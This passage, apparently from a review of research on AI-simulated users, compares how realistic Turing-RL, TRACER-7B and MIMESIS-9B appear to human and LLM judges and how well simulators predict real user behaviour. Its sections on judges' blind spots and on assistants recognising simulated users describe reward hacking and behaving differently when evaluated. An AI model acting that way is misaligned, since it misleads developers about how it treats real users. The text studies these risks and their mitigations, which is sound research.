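| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues treat a higher percentage as better. By that measure, the Turing reward significantly beat both alternatives on chat, while on Reddit it beat fine-tuning but not the similarity reward. However, if the aim is a simulator that people cannot tell from the real user, 57% is worse than 49% or 50%. Participants preferred the simulated chat replies to the real ones, as one would expect from a reward that is higher for beating the real reply than for tying with it.

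The near-chance scores of the other two chat simulators don't prove that their replies were realistic either, because people missed differences that a language model could find. In a comparison on 50 users from each source, Sonnet identified the real reply more reliably than a majority of the human participants for most sources, including those two simulators. Sonnet did no better than people on Turing-RL's chat replies, so training had removed or disguised many of those differences.

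### Two simulators trained in other ways

*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a near-chance result for a simulator trained without any human-or-AI verdicts. The study used real conversations on a mobile app between customers and businesses' automated agents, in which the business wants the customer to leave contact details. Claude 4.5 Sonnet first scored each customer message for intent, from 0 (the customer has left) to 5 (the customer gives contact details).

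After fine-tuning on these conversations, the simulator talked to a fixed assistant and was rewarded for how closely each conversation followed the real one. Half of the reward was for ending at the same intent score as the real customer. Another 30% was for a similar rise and fall in intent, with some allowance for differences in pace, and the remaining 20% was for correct formatting.

In 500 sessions, trained annotators compared a real and a simulated conversation with the same customer profile and tried to pick the real one. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the customer, 61.8% of the time against the version of TRACER with fine-tuning only, and 49.5% of the time against the full TRACER-7B. The annotators were better prepared than most lay judges because they had a written guide to the signs of AI, including a warning that a good simulator might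 add typos on purpose.

If each session received one independent verdict, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 53%, narrow enough to show equivalence within five points. But the annotation team had only ten members, so the verdicts were probably not independent and the true interval is wider.

MIMESIS-9B appears to have done much worse. Its developers trained it on 21 million examples of human conversation and on 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported their thoughts. They then rewarded it on 24 tasks, one of which required it to act out 13 difficult habits of real users, such as adding requirements late or refusing to clarify. Even though two of these tasks appear to come from *SimulatorArena*, when a language model compared MIMESIS-9B's conversations with real ones from *SimulatorArena*, its accuracy was still 38.7 points from chance, which means it was right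 in either about 89% or about 11% of comparisons.

As noted earlier, MIMESIS-9B was slightly harder to detect than Claude Opus 5 but less like people in writing style. Ratings of interaction style also disagree with the detection scores:

| Simulator | Distance from chance | Writing style (1–5) | Interaction style (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 3.92 | 3.90 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.7 | 3.88 | 3.91 |
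| GPT-5.5 | 48.7 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

MIMESIS-9B did not have the best score for interaction style either. The three models in the table rank in exactly the reverse order on interaction style as on being hard to detect, although the differences in style are tiny. MIMESIS-9B was harder to detect than Opus 5 by only 3.6 points, and the uncertainty on Opus 5's score alone is 1.9.

### Why the results cannot be ranked

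It would be a mistake to conclude that TRACER-7B is far more realistic than MIMESIS-9B. The tests differed in almost every respect that affects a score:

| | Turing-RL | TRACER-7B | MIMESIS-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Online participants | Trained annotators | Language model |
| Material | Single replies | Whole customer-service conversations | Whole conversations about maths or writing |
| Judge chose the real user | 43% (chat), 50% (Reddit) | 49.5% | About 89% or 11% |

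A language model can tell apart conversations that people can't. Human annotators were close to chance at identifying the simulated users of *SWE-Together*, while an LLM judge was far from chance, though on different transcripts. So MIMESIS-9B might have scored near 50% with the TRACER annotators, and TRACER-7B might have done badly with an LLM judge.

The amount of text matters too, since a whole conversation reveals more than a single reply. It is safer to compare each system with the other simulators in its own study, which faced the same judges with the same material. By that comparison, training made a very large difference for TRACER and a modest one for MIMESIS-9B, whose developers tested it against stronger models.

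The TRACER score is also a more reliable sign of realism than a similar score for a system trained on judges' verdicts. TRACER-7B's training did not reward it for fooling a judge, so it had no opportunity to learn a judge's weaknesses.

### Learning the judge's blind spots

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if their training judge has systematic blind spots, the simulator may learn to exploit them instead of becoming more human. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, for example, GPT-4 tended to label the longer answer as the human one. A simulator rewarded by GPT-4 would have learned to write longer answers, and its score would have risen even as it became less like people.

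Kang and colleagues cite an experiment with a similar result, in which rewards from a judge made a simulator assign lower probability to what people had really said. This shows that a judge's approval and closeness to real human replies can move in opposite directions. It doesn't prove that the simulator sounded less human, since in Wang and colleagues' study the likelihood reward produced less humanlike replies than the Turing reward.

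The best defence is to test the finished simulator with judges that were not used in training. Wang and colleagues did this with their 360 participants, and some of the improvement carried over. However, people and language models can miss the same flaws, and adding human judges will not reveal those.

Another problem arises even when the judge makes no systematic mistakes, because it rates one reply at a time. In the earlier invented example of customer-service chats, half of the people end with "thanks" and the rest with a long thank-you or no reply. If the judge rates "thanks" as the most human ending, a simulator scores highest by ending every chat that way. Each ending is believable on its own, but the simulated customers as a group are not, since the chance that ten real customers in a row would write "thanks" is about 0.1%.

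Kang and colleagues use this argument to explain how AI witnesses can beat people in Turing tests. A model does best by always giving the most humanlike answer, whereas real people give varied answers, some of which seem less human. They therefore agree with those who count a 70% pass rate as a failure to match people.

### Retraining the judge after every update

Their solution is a classifier that compares collections of real and simulated replies and learns again after each change to the simulator. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator and a classifier train against each other. An ideal classifier that has learned from equal numbers of real and simulated examples gives a message $x$ this probability of being human:

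$$D(x) = \frac{P_H(x)}{P_H(x) + P_A(x)}$$

As before, $P_H(x)$ and $P_A(x)$ are the probabilities that a person and the AI produce $x$. If the simulator has settled on "thanks" every time, the retrained classifier gives these results:

| Last message | People | Simulator | Probability of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thanks" | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| Long thank-you | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| No reply | 40% | 0% | 100% |

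"Thanks" now earns the lowest reward, so the next update makes the simulator use the other endings more often. Once it uses each ending as often as people do, the classifier gives every ending a 50% chance of being human, and no change can improve the reward. Updates have to be small, because a simulator that switched entirely to silence would also be easy to detect.

Kang and colleagues propose this method but do not test it. They expect it to need a very large amount of data, since language models have already learned from enormous collections of human text. They recommend giving the classifier a language model's internal state rather than only a numerical summary of each message's meaning, because how people say something may reveal more than what they say.

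Retraining the classifier also has drawbacks. Classifiers pick up trivial traces, such as the way a website stored its line breaks, and a simulator trained against a classifier would learn to copy them. The reward also stops measuring progress, because a score of 50% against this week's classifier isn't comparable to 50% against last week's. A developer would still need a separate judge that is never used in training.

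Another option is to start with a model whose writing already varies as people's does. Kang and colleagues compared base models with the assistants built from them. They used MAUVE, which compares whole collections of text and gives a score of 1 when it finds no difference. Base models scored 0.95–0.97 on Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations, and the assistant versions scored much lower. Letting an assistant choose among several replies from a base model kept the score almost as high. But MAUVE relied on the kind of numerical summaries that the researchers warn about, so it could give a high score despite differences in how the messages were written.

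### When the assistant recognises the simulated user

The assistant being trained could also judge whether its users are human. Kang and colleagues worry that it could learn to recognise simulated users and improve its behaviour only for them. Its scores would then rise throughout training without any benefit to real customers. To prevent this, they suggest training the simulator against a classifier that reads the assistant's internal state, so that the state does not reveal whether a user is real or simulated.

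The MIMESIS result makes the worry plausible, since a language model could distinguish even a specially trained simulator from real users. It doesn't show that an assistant would do so, because the judge was given a real and a simulated conversation and told to find the real one, while an assistant talks to one user at a time and has a different task.

*MIMESIS* trained one agent with MIMESIS-9B as the user and another with GPT-5.5, then tested both with nine simulated users that neither had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS-9B did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points compared with 26.1, so it had evidently learned more than how to please one simulator. But all nine users were language models, and only a test with people could rule out the possibility that the agent had learned to treat simulated users differently from people.

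### Sounding human and behaving as people do

A simulated customer can write exactly like a real one and still buy things that no real customer would. The TRACER experiments measured both writing and behavior, as the next table shows. Among the real customers, 51.2% gave their contact details.

| Simulated customer | Annotators found the real customer | Gave contact details | Same outcome as the real customer |
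|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | over 98% | 40.8% | 56.4% |
| TRACER, fine-tuning only | 61.8% | 12.2% | 57.6% |
| TRACER-7B | 49.5% | 50.5% | 79.2% |

The fine-tuned version sounded far more human than Gemini, but a business that used it to predict sales leads would have expected less than a quarter of the real number. Gemini came closer to the real total even though annotators almost always recognized it as AI. Neither was much better than chance at predicting what a particular customer would do.

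Rewarding TRACER for realistic decisions improved its behaviour and made it harder to detect. Annotators had called 13.8% of the fine-tuned version's conversations mechanical and 9.6% out of character. After reinforcement learning, these figures fell to 4.4% and 1.4%. Sounding human in a long conversation seems to depend partly on making the decisions a real customer would make.

The results for MIMESIS-9B on τ-bench also show that a model can simulate users' behaviour more accurately without sounding more like them. Its communication style was no closer to people's than GPT-5.5's was: it scored 51.8 out of 100, compared with 55.2. Yet when it played the user, the agent's success rates differed from those with real users by an average of 7 points, compared with 19 for GPT-5.5. MIMESIS-9B is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to know how often an agent will succeed, even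 though an LLM judge can easily spot it.

### Do simulated users rate assistants as people do?

*SimulatorArena* measures usefulness directly, alongside its LLM-judged Turing test. In the study, 107 people talked to nine assistants about maths problems or documents they were writing, and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. Simulated users then held conversations with the assistants on the same tasks, and a language model rated the assistants. The researchers sorted the ratings for each task into 27 groups, by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type. They compared the human and model ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the groups in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

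| Simulated user | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Without a user profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| With a user profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The profiles described what a person knew or wanted and how they wrote, with more than 25 details such as grammar and message length. They made the simulated messages more useful and more like real ones.

That agreement is limited to the effect of adding profiles, and doesn't show that the hardest simulator to detect will also give the best ratings. The details that helped most depended on the task. For maths, they were habits that shape the conversation, such as how often the user asks for clarification. For documents, the simulator needed the full profile, including the person's background and preferences. Even with profiles, simulators had trouble making grammar mistakes and avoiding formal maths notation. These failures would help a judge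 spot the simulator but would probably have little effect on how well an assistant teaches algebra.

The correlations may also overstate how well the profiles work, because the researchers extracted the profiles from the same conversations that the simulators had to reproduce. If a bad assistant annoyed someone, the profile could describe that person as critical, and the simulated user would then criticise that assistant too. A developer testing a new assistant has no such conversation to draw on. Individual users are also hard to match, since two people who discussed the same document topic with the same assistant gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time. The correlations describe group averages, so they do not show whether a simulator can predict what one user will think.

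A rank correlation also doesn't show whether the simulated rates are too high or too low. Chen and colleagues had people play the customer in 100 situations with each of seven assistants, and counted how often they left contact details. TRACER's ranking of the assistants almost matched the ranking based on these counts, with a correlation of 0.955. But its simulated customers left their details more often than the people did with every assistant, by 11 percentage points on average. A business could reasonably use TRACER to choose between assistants, but should be more careful about using it to forecast how many customers will leave their details. The people were acting a part too, so their rates may not match those of real customers either.
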